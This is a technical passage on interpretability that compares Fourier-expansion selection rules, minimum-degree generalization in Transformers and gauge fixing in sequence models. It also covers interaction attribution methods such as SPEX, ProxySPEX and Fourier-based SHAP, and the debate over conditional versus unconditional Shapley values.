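The table applies four selection rules to the four-point example.

| What the rule minimises | Result | Number of terms | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared coefficients | All eight groups, with 1/8 each | 8 | 1/8 |
| Degree profile | (x3 + x4)/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Number of terms | Any one of the eight groups, with coefficient 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | Any division of 1 among the eight groups without negative coefficients | 1 to 8 | 1/8 to 1 |

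Minimising the degree profile means first minimising the squared weight on the largest groups of variables, then on the next largest, and so on. Single variables are enough to fit these four rows, so all larger groups get zero weight. That leaves functions of the form a·x3 + (1 - a)x4, whose sum of squared coefficients is smallest at a = 1/2.

Minimising the number of terms is the natural choice for someone who believes that the model computes a single parity, but the data cannot determine which of the eight it is. Minimising the sum of absolute values doesn't select a single expansion either, since all the other results in the table tie for the smallest sum. Ferrere and colleagues' penalised regression on scaled parities is another rule of this kind.

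These functions differ on inputs outside the data. If X5 flips in the first row, g falls from 1 to 0, while (X3 + X4)/2 stays at 1. At (1,1,-1,-1,1), X3 and X4 are both -1, X1X2 is 1 and g is 0.

### Why zero is not neutral

Shifting the majority function's outputs already showed that zero is not a neutral filler. In the four-point example, adding 1 to every observed output turns 1, -1, -1, 1 into 2, 0, 0, 2 and adds 4/32 = 1/8 to the coefficient of every parity that equals 1 in all four rows. The coefficients of ∅, {3,4}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, and of the same four groups with element 5 included, all rise from 0 to 1/8.

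The spectrum now has 16 coefficients of 1/8, including one that looks like a three-way interaction among X1, X2 and X3. If the shift is 10 instead of 1, the eight new coefficients become 1.25 each, ten times as large as the ones that describe how the output varies. A search for large coefficients would then find the constant parities first, even though adding the same constant to every logit does not change a classifier's predictions.

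ActSpec's filter would reject most of these groups in the four-point example, because their members determine one another exactly. The problem is harder to remove when the overlap is partial. Adding c to every observed output adds c·b(S)·|D|/2^n to the coefficient of S, where b(S) is the average of χ_S over the data. For a neuron that is on in 10% of patterns, b is -0.8, so the neuron's coefficient changes by almost as much as the constant term does.

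There are two simple repairs. The first is to subtract the mean of the observed outputs before projecting and add it back afterwards, which is the same as filling the gaps with that mean. By Parseval's identity, this gives the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, excluding the constant term, just as penalised regression usually leaves the intercept unpenalised. The second is to analyse the difference between two classes' logits. This also removes shifts that vary from one example to the next, and filling a gap with zero then means that the two classes tie. Neither repair changes the equal shares of {3}, {4} and {1,2}, or removes X5.

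### The minimum-degree interpolator

The degree rule is especially interesting because some networks follow it during training. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what a network computes on inputs that its training data leave out entirely. The paper extends a 2023 conference paper.

A function's degree profile is its squared coefficients added up by group size, listed from the largest size to the smallest. Majority of three has 1/4 on the triple, 0 on pairs, 3/4 on single variables and 0 on the constant, so its profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). Of two functions, the one with the lower profile has the smaller number at the first entry where their profiles differ. The minimum-degree interpolator has the lowest profile of all functions that fit the data.

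There is only one such function. If two different interpolators had the same profile, their average would also fit the data. Averaging two different lists of coefficients with equal sums of squares gives a list with a smaller sum of squares, so the average would have a lower profile than either.

The polynomials that equal zero at every observed input form the vanishing ideal of the observed set. Adding a member of this ideal to one interpolator gives another, and we can reach every interpolator this way. In the four-point example, x5 - 1, x3 - x4 and x3 - x1x2 generate the ideal, which means that every other member is a sum of multiples of these three.

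Abbe and colleagues' own example is majority of three when the first two voters never both vote -1. At least one of x1 and x2 is then always 1, so (1 - x1)(1 - x2) is zero throughout the data. Multiplying it by x3/2 and adding it to majority gives

(x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2 + x3(1 - x1)(1 - x2)/2 = (x1 + x2 + 2x3 - x1x3 - x2x3)/2.

This expansion no longer has a term for the triple, and it is the minimum-degree interpolator. It agrees with majority on all six observed inputs. At the two missing inputs, (-1,-1,1) and (-1,-1,-1), it returns 1 and -3, while majority returns -1 at both. Zero-filling returns 0 at both, and its expansion still has a coefficient of -1/2 on the triple.

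A low-degree function can have extreme outputs away from the data, as the value of -3 suggests. For example, if the data for the parity of three bits never contain more than one -1, the minimum-degree interpolator is x1 + x2 + x3 - 2. When all three bits are -1, it gives -5, while the parity is -1. For a parity of k bits and data with at most r values of -1, Abbe and colleagues prove that the interpolator's average squared error is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient C(k - 1, r). With k = 15 and r = 6, this bound is about nine million. They offer this as an explanation of why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones.

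### Why some models learn it

Abbe and colleagues' most general proof concerns random features models. These are networks with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights, leaving the first-layer weights at their random starting values. Each hidden unit computes a function of the d inputs, with its own Fourier coefficients. For suitable activation functions, the squared coefficient of a group of k variables averages about 1/d^k. Building a term on a large group therefore takes much larger output weights than building one on a small group.

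Gradient descent from zero finds the output weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. In terms of the resulting function h, this means minimising roughly

Σ_S d^|S| ĥ(S)².

As d grows, the penalty for a larger group outweighs any reduction in the penalty for smaller ones, and the solution approaches the minimum-degree interpolator. The proof assumes that the target and the pattern of missing inputs involve only a fixed number of variables, however many others there are.

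This formula also connects the degree rule to zero-filling. Let w be the factor by which the penalty rises for each additional variable in a group. Setting w = 1 gives the plain sum of squares and therefore zero-filling, and the limit of large w gives the degree rule. For values in between, the coefficients in the block of {3} are proportional to 1/w^|S|. The table shows each group's share of the output.

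| Groups | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 10 | Limit of large w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3}, {4} | 12.5% | 25.4% | 43.3% | 50% |
| {1,2}, {3,5}, {4,5} | 12.5% | 12.7% | 4.3% | 0 |
| {1,2,5} | 12.5% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 12.5% | 3.2% | 0.04% | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.004% | 0 |

Even a modest penalty on size removes most of the misleading five-variable term. The penalty never distinguishes {3} from {4}, and it disfavors {1,2} whether or not the model computes X1X2.

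Which expansion a model learns depends on its activation function. ReLU units have very small coefficients on products of an odd number of variables when that number is three or more, so a ReLU model has little bias toward a product of three variables over a product of four. Abbe and colleagues trained random features models on x0x1x2 + x0x3x4x5 with x0 always equal to 1. With a polynomial activation, the model dropped x0 from both terms. With ReLU, it reduced x0x1x2 to x1x2 but gave x3x4x5 and x0x3x4x5 equal coefficients.

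Two further proofs apply to networks that can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. Both show that if one input is constant, like X5, its coefficient shrinks towards zero as the initial weights get smaller, and the constant term takes over its contribution. One proof covers networks in which each input has its own chain of weights, and the other covers fully connected networks with two layers. For deeper fully connected networks, the result is still a conjecture.

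### Experiments with Transformers

For Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Abbe and colleagues rely on experiments. They used a version in which every position can draw on information from every other, gave it 15 input bits and repeated each experiment ten times. One target was x0x1 - 1.25x1x2 + 1.5x2x0, and all training inputs had x0x1x2 = 1. On these inputs, the product of any two of the three variables equals the third, just as X1X2 equals X3 in the four-point example. The Transformer learned a function very close to x2 - 1.25x0 + 1.5x1, which replaces each product with the single variable it equals.

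An ordinary feed-forward network with four hidden layers followed the rule only partly, keeping some weight on the larger groups. Higher learning rates could increase this weight. When the target was a parity of four bits, one of them constant, and there were no other inputs, the Transformer almost recovered the full four-way product. With a few irrelevant inputs added, it dropped the constant bit.

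Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention on the parity of two bits out of 16, with one of the two held at 1. Without position labels, the model dropped the constant bit in most placements. But when the target was x0x1 and x0 was constant, it learned 0.45x1 + 0.55x0x1. With position labels, the largest average coefficient on the product was 0.17. The spectrum learned for the same parity can therefore depend on where its variables are in the sequence.

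An analyst or developer with extra knowledge can also change which function a network learns. One target that Abbe and colleagues tested was a sum of 15 products of three variables, with the same form repeated around a cycle of variables. One combination of the first three bits was missing from the data, and the Transformer replaced the affected product with terms with fewer variables. They then added a penalty for changes in the output when the input bits are reordered. This recovered most of the missing product and reduced the error on unseen inputs from 8.14 to 0.95.

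### Early exceptions

Soon after the original conference paper, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found a counterexample in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* The target was the logical AND of 20 bits. In half of the training inputs every bit was 1, and the rest had a single 0 among the first 15 bits. The last five bits were always 1 in training, and they prove that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores constant bits. It would therefore give the wrong answer whenever the only 0 was among the last five. Their causal-attention Transformer got every such test input right.

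Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way Transformers compute. One attention layer can search the whole sequence for a 0, whereas ignoring the last five positions would complicate the computation. They suggest that Transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the data, written in a small language of operations that Transformers perform easily. Abbe and colleagues reply that the target used every available input, and that the degree rule applies again once there are enough irrelevant inputs. The example shows that a network can be sensitive to a variable that never changed in training, even though the degree rule would assign that variable no weight.

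In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) examined inputs with more than two values. They trained a random features model on a target that was always 1, with x1 also held at 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, but the model approached (2/5)x1 + 3/5 when the other inputs had at least three possible values. The minimum-degree rule still held if the random first-layer weights were small enough, or if the inputs were complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle, of which +1 and -1 are the simplest case. Transformers trained on integer inputs followed the rule in some experiments but not in others. The evidence for the rule therefore applies more readily to on-off inputs than to the continuous activations behind an on-off pattern.

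### Results from 2026

Newer experiments show the same basic effect. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on the parity of two bits with one of the four combinations missing. If the missing combination is (-1,-1), the minimum-degree interpolator x1 + x2 - 1 gives -3 there, while the true parity is 1. In all five runs, standard Transformers got every seen input right and every unseen input wrong.

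Ma and colleagues then added an adjustable mask to the attention layer that initially favoured the interactions relevant to the task. With the same training data, accuracy on the unseen inputs rose from 0% to 100%. On a three-bit majority task, it rose from 60% to 100%. They had to design each mask with the correct rule in mind, so the method cannot discover an unknown rule. The results do show that two networks can fit the same rows perfectly and still compute different functions because of their architecture. The standard networks' accuracy on the majority task also varied across runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so chance in training can also affect which function a network learns.

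Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, say the earlier evidence was limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. They prove a bound on a Transformer's test error. One part of the bound grows with the number of Fourier terms in the target times the cube of their degree. The proof assumes that training finds a solution with small parameters, and that perturbing those parameters changes the loss little. Solutions in their experiments met this requirement by a wide margin.

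The bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples for a target made of ten pairs on 20 bits, but this version relies partly on measurements. The purely mathematical version needs about two billion examples, more than the 1,048,576 possible inputs. The bound supports the view that low-degree targets are easier to learn. But it concerns new inputs drawn in the same way as the training data, so it does not establish which function a Transformer will compute on inputs that never occur.

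*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) supports a different kind of simplicity. It proves that Transformers with random weights are biased towards low sensitivity, meaning that few single-bit flips change the output. For long enough inputs, there is always some input at which no single flip changes the output. The paper also reports that the bias persists after training.

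Low sensitivity and low degree often go together, but as selection rules they can pick different functions. In the four-point example, one function that fits the data equals -1 on the two observed inputs with output -1, and 1 everywhere else. Each of these two inputs has five neighbours, all with output 1, so an average input has 0.625 flips that change the output, compared with 1 for X3. Among functions with ±1 outputs, the lowest-sensitivity fit is therefore a constant with two memorised exceptions, and its spectrum includes groups of every size. A general bias towards simple functions is too vague to determine a spectrum. To find out which function a particular network computes, an analyst has to query it outside the data, since two models that agree on the data can have learned different rules.

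### The same ambiguity in sequence models

Gauge freedoms in biologists' sequence models are the same kind of ambiguity. In the smallest case, a one-hot model has one position and two possible characters, A and B. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) uses outputs of 0 for A and 2 for B. A constant of 0 with character values of 0 and 2 fits these outputs, but so does a constant of z with character values of -z and 2 - z, for any z.

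Fixing the gauge means adding a condition that leaves only one value of z. The table compares the zero-sum and wild-type conventions with two others.

| Convention | Constant | A | B | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (only the highest-order terms) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Euclidean (smallest sum of squares) | 2/3 | -2/3 | 4/3 | 8/3 |
| Zero-sum (A and B cancel) | 1 | -1 | 1 | 3 |
| Wild-type, with B as the reference | 2 | -2 | 0 | 8 |

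With the zero-sum convention, the constant is the average output and the other two numbers are departures from it. Posfai and colleagues derive the first three conventions from one weighted sum of squares. Each parameter's weight includes one factor of λ for every position the parameter covers, multiplied by the fraction of sequences it applies to. Setting λ to 0 gives the trivial convention, setting it to the number of characters gives the Euclidean one, and letting it grow without limit gives the zero-sum one. λ has the same role as w in the four-point example, although the two literatures developed separately.

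If we code A as -1 and B as +1, the zero-sum result is the Fourier expansion 1 + x. The same holds for longer binary sequences. A full one-hot model of three bits has 27 parameters for eight outputs, but under the zero-sum convention all parameters for the same group of positions are equal up to sign. This leaves at most eight distinct absolute values, which are those of the Fourier coefficients. Using the Fourier expansion on the full cube therefore already fixes the gauge.

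The choice of convention can change an apparently factual conclusion. In the pairwise model that Posfai and colleagues fitted to GB1, the natural protein scores 4.47 above the average sequence. Under the zero-sum convention, single positions contribute 2.32 of this and pairs contribute 2.15, so nearly half of the advantage seems to come from interactions. With the natural protein as the reference, its whole score is in the constant and the pairs contribute nothing. Both descriptions are correct, because the first compares the natural protein with the average sequence and the second compares other sequences with the natural protein.

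Using fewer features can remove the need to choose, but *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025) argues that it makes the coefficients harder to interpret. For example, three characters can be coded with two features, as (1,0), (0,1) and (-1,-1). If the characters have effects of 2, -1 and -1, the two coefficients are 2 and -1. Swapping the effects of the first and third characters changes the coefficients to -1 and -1, and the effect of 2 now belongs to the third character, which has no coefficient of its own. In a one-hot model, the same swap would only reorder the three coefficients.

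### GaugeFixer and the treatment of missing data

Converting a large model from one convention to another used to require a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which became impractical beyond about ten thousand parameters. GaugeFixer, a Python package that Martí-Gómez and colleagues released in 2026, applies a small matrix to one sequence position at a time. It converts models with millions of parameters in a few seconds on a laptop, and the same procedure can compute Fourier coefficients.

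Martí-Gómez and colleagues tested it on a stretch of nine DNA letters that affects how strongly bacteria translate a gene into protein. The full one-hot model has 1,953,125 parameters for only 262,144 possible sequences, so nearly 1.7 million parameters are redundant. The motif AGGAG can begin at five places in this stretch. They expressed the model under five conventions, each with the motif fixed at one of these places and the other letters averaged over. The constant term is then the mean activity for that placement. It was highest when the motif began 11 or 12 letters before the start of the gene, and much lower when it began nine letters before. Most mutations of the motif reduced activity, in a similar pattern at all five places.

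This work separates two steps that are easy to confuse, estimating missing outputs and choosing how to write the function. The experiment had measured 257,565 of the sequences, or 98%. An earlier statistical analysis estimated the outputs of the rest, and GaugeFixer then selected an expansion of the completed function. Zero-filling belongs to the estimation step because it supplies outputs for unmeasured inputs.

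The distinction also helps separate two kinds of redundancy in a network. In Yerrapati and colleagues' exclusive-or network, the twelve missing patterns can never arise in normal operation, so moving weight between duplicate parities changes no output on a real input, much like a change of gauge. But if X3 and X4 match only because the data contain no exceptions, moving weight from one to the other changes what the model would do when an exception appears.

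Penalizing squared coefficients makes both choices at once. *On learning functions over biological sequence space* (Petti, Martí-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to express the penalty's effect on the predictions as a prior, an assumption about the function before any data arrive. The results apply to any finite set of categorical features, including binary ones.

By the same reasoning, the plain sum of squared Fourier coefficients behind zero-filling corresponds to assuming that outputs at different inputs are unrelated and have mean zero. Observing one output then gives no information about the others, so the best guess for every unobserved output is 0. With the factor w, the assumed correlation between two outputs is multiplied by (w - 1)/(w + 1) for each bit in which their inputs differ. At w = 10 this multiplier is 0.82, so flipping X5 in the first row of the four-point example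 lowers the predicted output from 1 to 0.82 instead of to 0.

Petti and colleagues also show how to compute the uncertainty that remains in each coefficient, which a projected spectrum omits. Under the prior behind zero-filling, noiseless data reduce the variance of every Fourier coefficient by the fraction of inputs observed. In the four-point example that fraction is one eighth, so the coefficient of {3} keeps seven eighths of its initial variance. For the 64-neuron layer in Yerrapati and colleagues' digit classifier, the 60,000 training images reduce the variance by at most about three parts in a quadrillion.

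## Querying the model on every combination of inputs

Every rule for choosing an expansion fills in the outputs that the data leave open with a guess, but an analyst who can run the model can compute them instead. For example, suppose one model with five inputs computes X3 and another computes X1X2. Both fit the four rows of the four-point example, so they have the same projected function, with eight coefficients of 1/8. If we run them on all 32 inputs, we find that each has a single coefficient of 1, on {3} for the first model and on {1,2} for the second.

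A few queries are enough to distinguish these two models. Different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random inputs would miss the difference only about once in a thousand tries. The attributions also become sensible, because SHAP then assigns zero to X4 and X5 in both models.

### Masks as two-valued inputs

Masking the features of a sentence or an image makes the model's output a function of bits, as in Jin and colleagues' work, where each bit is +1 if a feature is kept and -1 if it is removed. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that this is not a simplification, because an input with n features has only 2^n masked versions once we fix a way of removing features.

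If the analyst keeps or masks each feature by an independent fair coin toss, all masks are equally likely and the parities are uncorrelated. In a finite sample of masks, two parities still overlap by chance, but with 10,000 masks their correlation is typically 0.01, and more queries reduce it further. Repeating the same four rows in the four-point example would not reduce the overlap there.

Zhang and colleagues also argue for looking beyond the original input, because an explanation that adds up correctly for one input can mislead about its neighbours. Suppose a medical model recommends 4 units of insulin, and a method attributes 1 unit to sign A, 1 to B and 2 to C. A doctor would expect about 2 units for a patient without C, but the model might recommend 3. Their proposed remedy, based on an existing algorithm called Harmonica, fits one weighted sum of parities to the model's outputs on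 many random masks, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. It requires a list of candidate groups, which becomes very long with hundreds of features.

### SPEX

SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, avoids the list by deliberately using aliasing. Its masks form linear subspaces, like the observed set in the four-point example. Outputs on a subspace determine only the sum of the coefficients in each block, which is why the X3 and X1X2 models give the same outputs on the four rows. But SPEX can shift the whole set of masks by flipping chosen features, then query the model again. Flipping feature i reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains i.

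To try this on the two models, we flip one feature in each of the four original rows, record the model's output, multiply it by the value of X3 in the original row, and average the products.

| Feature flipped | X3 model | X1X2 model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| X1 | 1 | -1 |
| X2 | 1 | -1 |
| X3 | -1 | 1 |
| X4 | 1 | 1 |
| X5 | 1 | 1 |

The minus signs identify the group, which is {3} for the first model and {1,2} for the second. This takes 20 different inputs, because flipping X1 in the four rows gives the same four inputs as flipping X2. The saving over querying all 32 inputs is small here, but it grows quickly with the number of features.

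The full algorithm has three steps.

1. It draws three random subspaces. In the main experiments each has 256 masks. It shifts each subspace in several ways and runs the model on every resulting mask.
2. It computes a Fourier transform on each shifted subspace, which gives 256 block sums. If one coefficient dominates a block, its pattern of signs across the shifts identifies the group. SPEX estimates that coefficient, subtracts it from the other sums it contributes to, and repeats the search, since the subtraction may leave another block with one dominant coefficient.
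3. It uses the recovered coefficients as a substitute for the model and calculates attributions from them.

Flipping features one at a time would take 1,000 shifts for 1,000 features. SPEX takes its shifts from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, and needs 55. The code still works when some signs are wrong, which happens if smaller coefficients in the same block interfere. SPEX depends on the spectrum being sparse, meaning that a few coefficients account for most of the output, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail otherwise.

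They tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, judged whether film reviews were positive, with words as features. In the other two, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered questions. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features, and DROP requires operations such as counting and adding, with words as features. For these two, the output measured how likely the model still was to generate its original answer.

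Faithfulness is the R² between the recovered function and the model on 10,000 new random masks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output. The last column gives the best score among methods that list every group up to a fixed size, where those methods were feasible.

| Task | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
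| Reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | not feasible |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

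The results for long inputs are the most impressive, because earlier methods could not find interactions there at all. The shortest inputs are a weak test, because SPEX's budget for 8 to 11 features was 16,128 queries, and 11 features have only 2,048 masks. The budget rose to 43,008 queries for about a thousand features. Up to 14 features, running every mask would take fewer queries than SPEX and give the exact spectrum. On the question-answering tasks, much of the variation remained unexplained, so a list of the strongest groups there is an incomplete description of the model.

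In one case study, Kang and colleagues checked an explanation by editing the prompt. They used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the remark should have made the right answer easier. The shortened text is an ordinary prompt, so this evidence does not depend on how the model handles heavily masked text.

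### ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues used a second regularity to reduce the number of queries. In the spectra that SPEX recovered, a large coefficient on a group usually came with large coefficients on smaller groups inside it. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, they checked the groups formed by leaving out one member. In 20 samples each from a review task and an image-captioning task, on average more than 80% of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

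ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly at random and runs the model on them. It then fits gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Next, it computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working up from the leaves, which are constants. At a split on feature i, the coefficient on a group S is the average of the two branches' coefficients on S, and the coefficient on S with i added is half their difference. For example, if a tree splits on X1 and returns X2 on one side and -X2 on the other, the average is zero and half the difference is X2, so the tree's only term is X1X2. Finally, ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients, of which about 200 were usually enough, and refits them to the queried outputs if this improves the predictions.

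Butler and colleagues used between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) masks, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. They tested the three tasks above and also matched images to captions with the vision-language model CLIP, using image patches and words as features. The paper lists the question-answering model as an 8-billion-parameter Llama in the main text but a 3-billion-parameter one in the appendix. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a penalised regression on single features, and matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. It was only about three times faster than SPEX for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

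The X1X2 model is hard for this method because its spectrum has a term for the pair but none for either feature alone. Splitting on X1 alone leaves the average output at zero on both sides, so a tree built by taking the most useful split at each step gains nothing by starting there. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no smaller groups. The absence of an interaction from a ProxySPEX spectrum is therefore weaker evidence against a pure interaction than against one that builds on smaller effects.

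Work from 2026 treats both methods as established but questions part of the evidence. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites them as a practical way to extend interaction-based explanations to large models. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts the gains in faithfulness but finds a "persistent semantic gap". On HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues had compared SPEX's groups with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. The annotators listed sentences without grouping them, and a SPEX group containing only marked sentences gets full marks whether it has one sentence or three. Agreement with the annotators therefore shows that SPEX found relevant sentences but doesn't show that the model combined them.

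### SHAP values from one sparse spectrum

SPEX and ProxySPEX must be rerun for each input they explain. In *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025) query a model on its own binary inputs, recover one sparse spectrum for the whole cube, and use it to explain any number of inputs. The spectrum is exact for decision trees.

The second stage uses a short formula for the SHAP values of a single parity. SHAP compares the explained input with a background of other inputs. For one background input, let m be the number of members of the parity's group whose values differ between the two inputs. Changing these values one at a time reverses the parity's sign m times. If m is even, the parity returns to its original value and every member gets a SHAP value of zero. If m is odd, the total change is -2 times the parity's value at the background input, and the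 m members share it equally. Averaging over the background and adding up the parities gives exact SHAP values for the recovered function, without a sum over all subsets of features.

An earlier version of the paper, *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation* (2024), reports tests on four datasets with 13 to 236 binary features. The models were networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and collections of trees. Recovering the spectrum took from about ten seconds to several minutes. After that, computing SHAP values was 10 to 10,000 times faster than with an improved version of KernelSHAP, the standard sampling method.

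Gorji and colleagues tested the first stage by measuring the spectrum's accuracy on random strings of bits, but most such strings are not valid inputs when the bits encode categories. The SGEMM dataset has 40 bits and 241,600 rows, so a random string has about a one in 4.5 million chance of matching a row. A network's spectrum could fit well on average over all bit strings and still be wrong on nearly all the real data. Their comparison of the final SHAP values with those from long KernelSHAP runs is a better check, because it starts from the inputs being explained.

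### Unnatural inputs and the choice of replacement

Masked text has the same weakness. A random mask of a 256-word review almost always removes between 100 and 156 words, so the faithfulness scores measure how well a method predicts the model's response to text with about half its words missing. The original review is one of 2^256 versions and has almost no effect on the score. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues usually measure error in a neighbourhood of the input being explained. These inputs are more natural, but their masks are no longer balanced, so the parities overlap again.

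The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. Kang and colleagues replaced words with a placeholder for an unknown word, and blurred image patches. For example, suppose a model multiplies its first two inputs, and we explain its output at the all-ones input. If removal sets a feature to -1, the output is the parity of the two mask bits, with a single coefficient of 1 on the pair. If removal sets a feature to 0, its average in the data, the output is the logical AND of the mask bits, which is 1 when we keep both features and 0 otherwise. It has coefficients of 1/4 on the constant, on each feature and on the pair. The same model therefore has separate effects for X1 and X2 under the second replacement but not under the first.

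Some uses of masks avoid this problem. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each mask selected which images to train on, and the output was the trained classifier's margin on a test image. Any half of a training set is a reasonable training set, so the masked cases are close to ones that could arise in practice. This took much more computation, since each of the 300,000 queries required training a new classifier.

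### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Researchers have debated for years whether explanations should use inputs that don't appear in the data. The debate concerns Shapley values, but the same choice arises for Fourier coefficients. The original theory of SHAP averaged over missing features conditionally on the known ones, while its software approximated this with the simpler unconditional average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the unconditional average is itself the right quantity.

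Their reasoning is causal. The numbers fed into an algorithm cause its output, so to find out what one number contributes, we should change it and leave the others alone. This requires no assumption about causes in the outside world. An analyst can change the age entered in a form without assuming that the applicant could become younger. In their simplest example, two features always match, like X3 and X4. The conditional method splits the credit equally between them, while the unconditional method gives all of it to the one the model uses.

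They also report smaller errors for the unconditional method on linear models, but this adds little to the argument because their definition of the correct attribution favours that method. They defined it as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the unconditional Shapley value for a linear model.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that training does not constrain a model's output on impossible inputs. They tested this with a detector of unusual data points. Each point had 20 features, which normally agreed up to noise. In the unusual points, the first five contradicted the rest. The detector was perfectly accurate, and a correct explanation should have given those five features the highest scores. The unconditional method failed to do this in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in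 two-thirds when there was more. The conditional method was wrong far less often.

The replacement step caused this. Combining features from different points creates contradictions, so the method compared an unusual point with a background full of artificial unusual points. Someone who asks why a point differs from normal data needs a background of normal data, which the unconditional method did not provide. A defender of Janzing and colleagues could still say that the values correctly describe the detector's response to the artificial points, since the detector was right to flag them.

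Frye and colleagues' other main argument is that unconditional scores can miss a model's indirect dependence on a feature. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for using the person's sex. The two networks made identical predictions on 98.5% of the data. The unconditional score for sex fell to zero in the copy, while the conditional scores of the two networks stayed similar. If other features reveal a person's sex, a developer could use this kind of fine-tuning to make a biased model look fair.

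The zero correctly shows that changing only the recorded sex no longer affects the copy's decision. It doesn't show whether decisions still differ between men and women, which an auditor can check by comparing the decisions directly. The conditional score does indicate a possible proxy, but it cannot distinguish a model that uses sex (here, the X3 model) from one that uses features correlated with sex (the X1X2 model).

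Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between conditional and unconditional attributions depends on the application. In their first test, on a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by each method and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. Following the unconditional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. In the second test, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse regression tends to pick one gene from a correlated set and ignore the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit with genes that the regression had left out.

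The loan test inherently favors the unconditional method because both change features separately. Real applicants may be unable to change one feature without affecting others. In the gene test, it was simpler to apply the unconditional method to a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and this worked about as well. The regression took seconds to fit, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

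*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also lists difficult estimation as a disadvantage of the conditional approach, but some researchers accept this difficulty. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management because unconditional values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

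Chen and colleagues suggest that rewriting a model using independent factors could remove the conflict, since both methods agree when features are independent. We can do this in the four-point example by treating X1 and X2 as the only inputs and calculating the rest from them. Every combination then occurs in the data, so the parities do not overlap. But both models now compute X1X2, and the conflict disappears because we no longer ask which of the original variables each model reads.

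### Patterns that no input produces

Someone could type a text with half its words masked, strange as it is, and the model's response would be real behaviour. But a hidden layer may have activation patterns that no input can produce. In the exclusive-or network of Yerrapati and colleagues, for example, no input turns AND on while OR is off. Suppose that network's output layer subtracts AND from OR, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

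| OR | AND | Can occur? | OR - AND | OR × (1 - AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | -1 | 0 |

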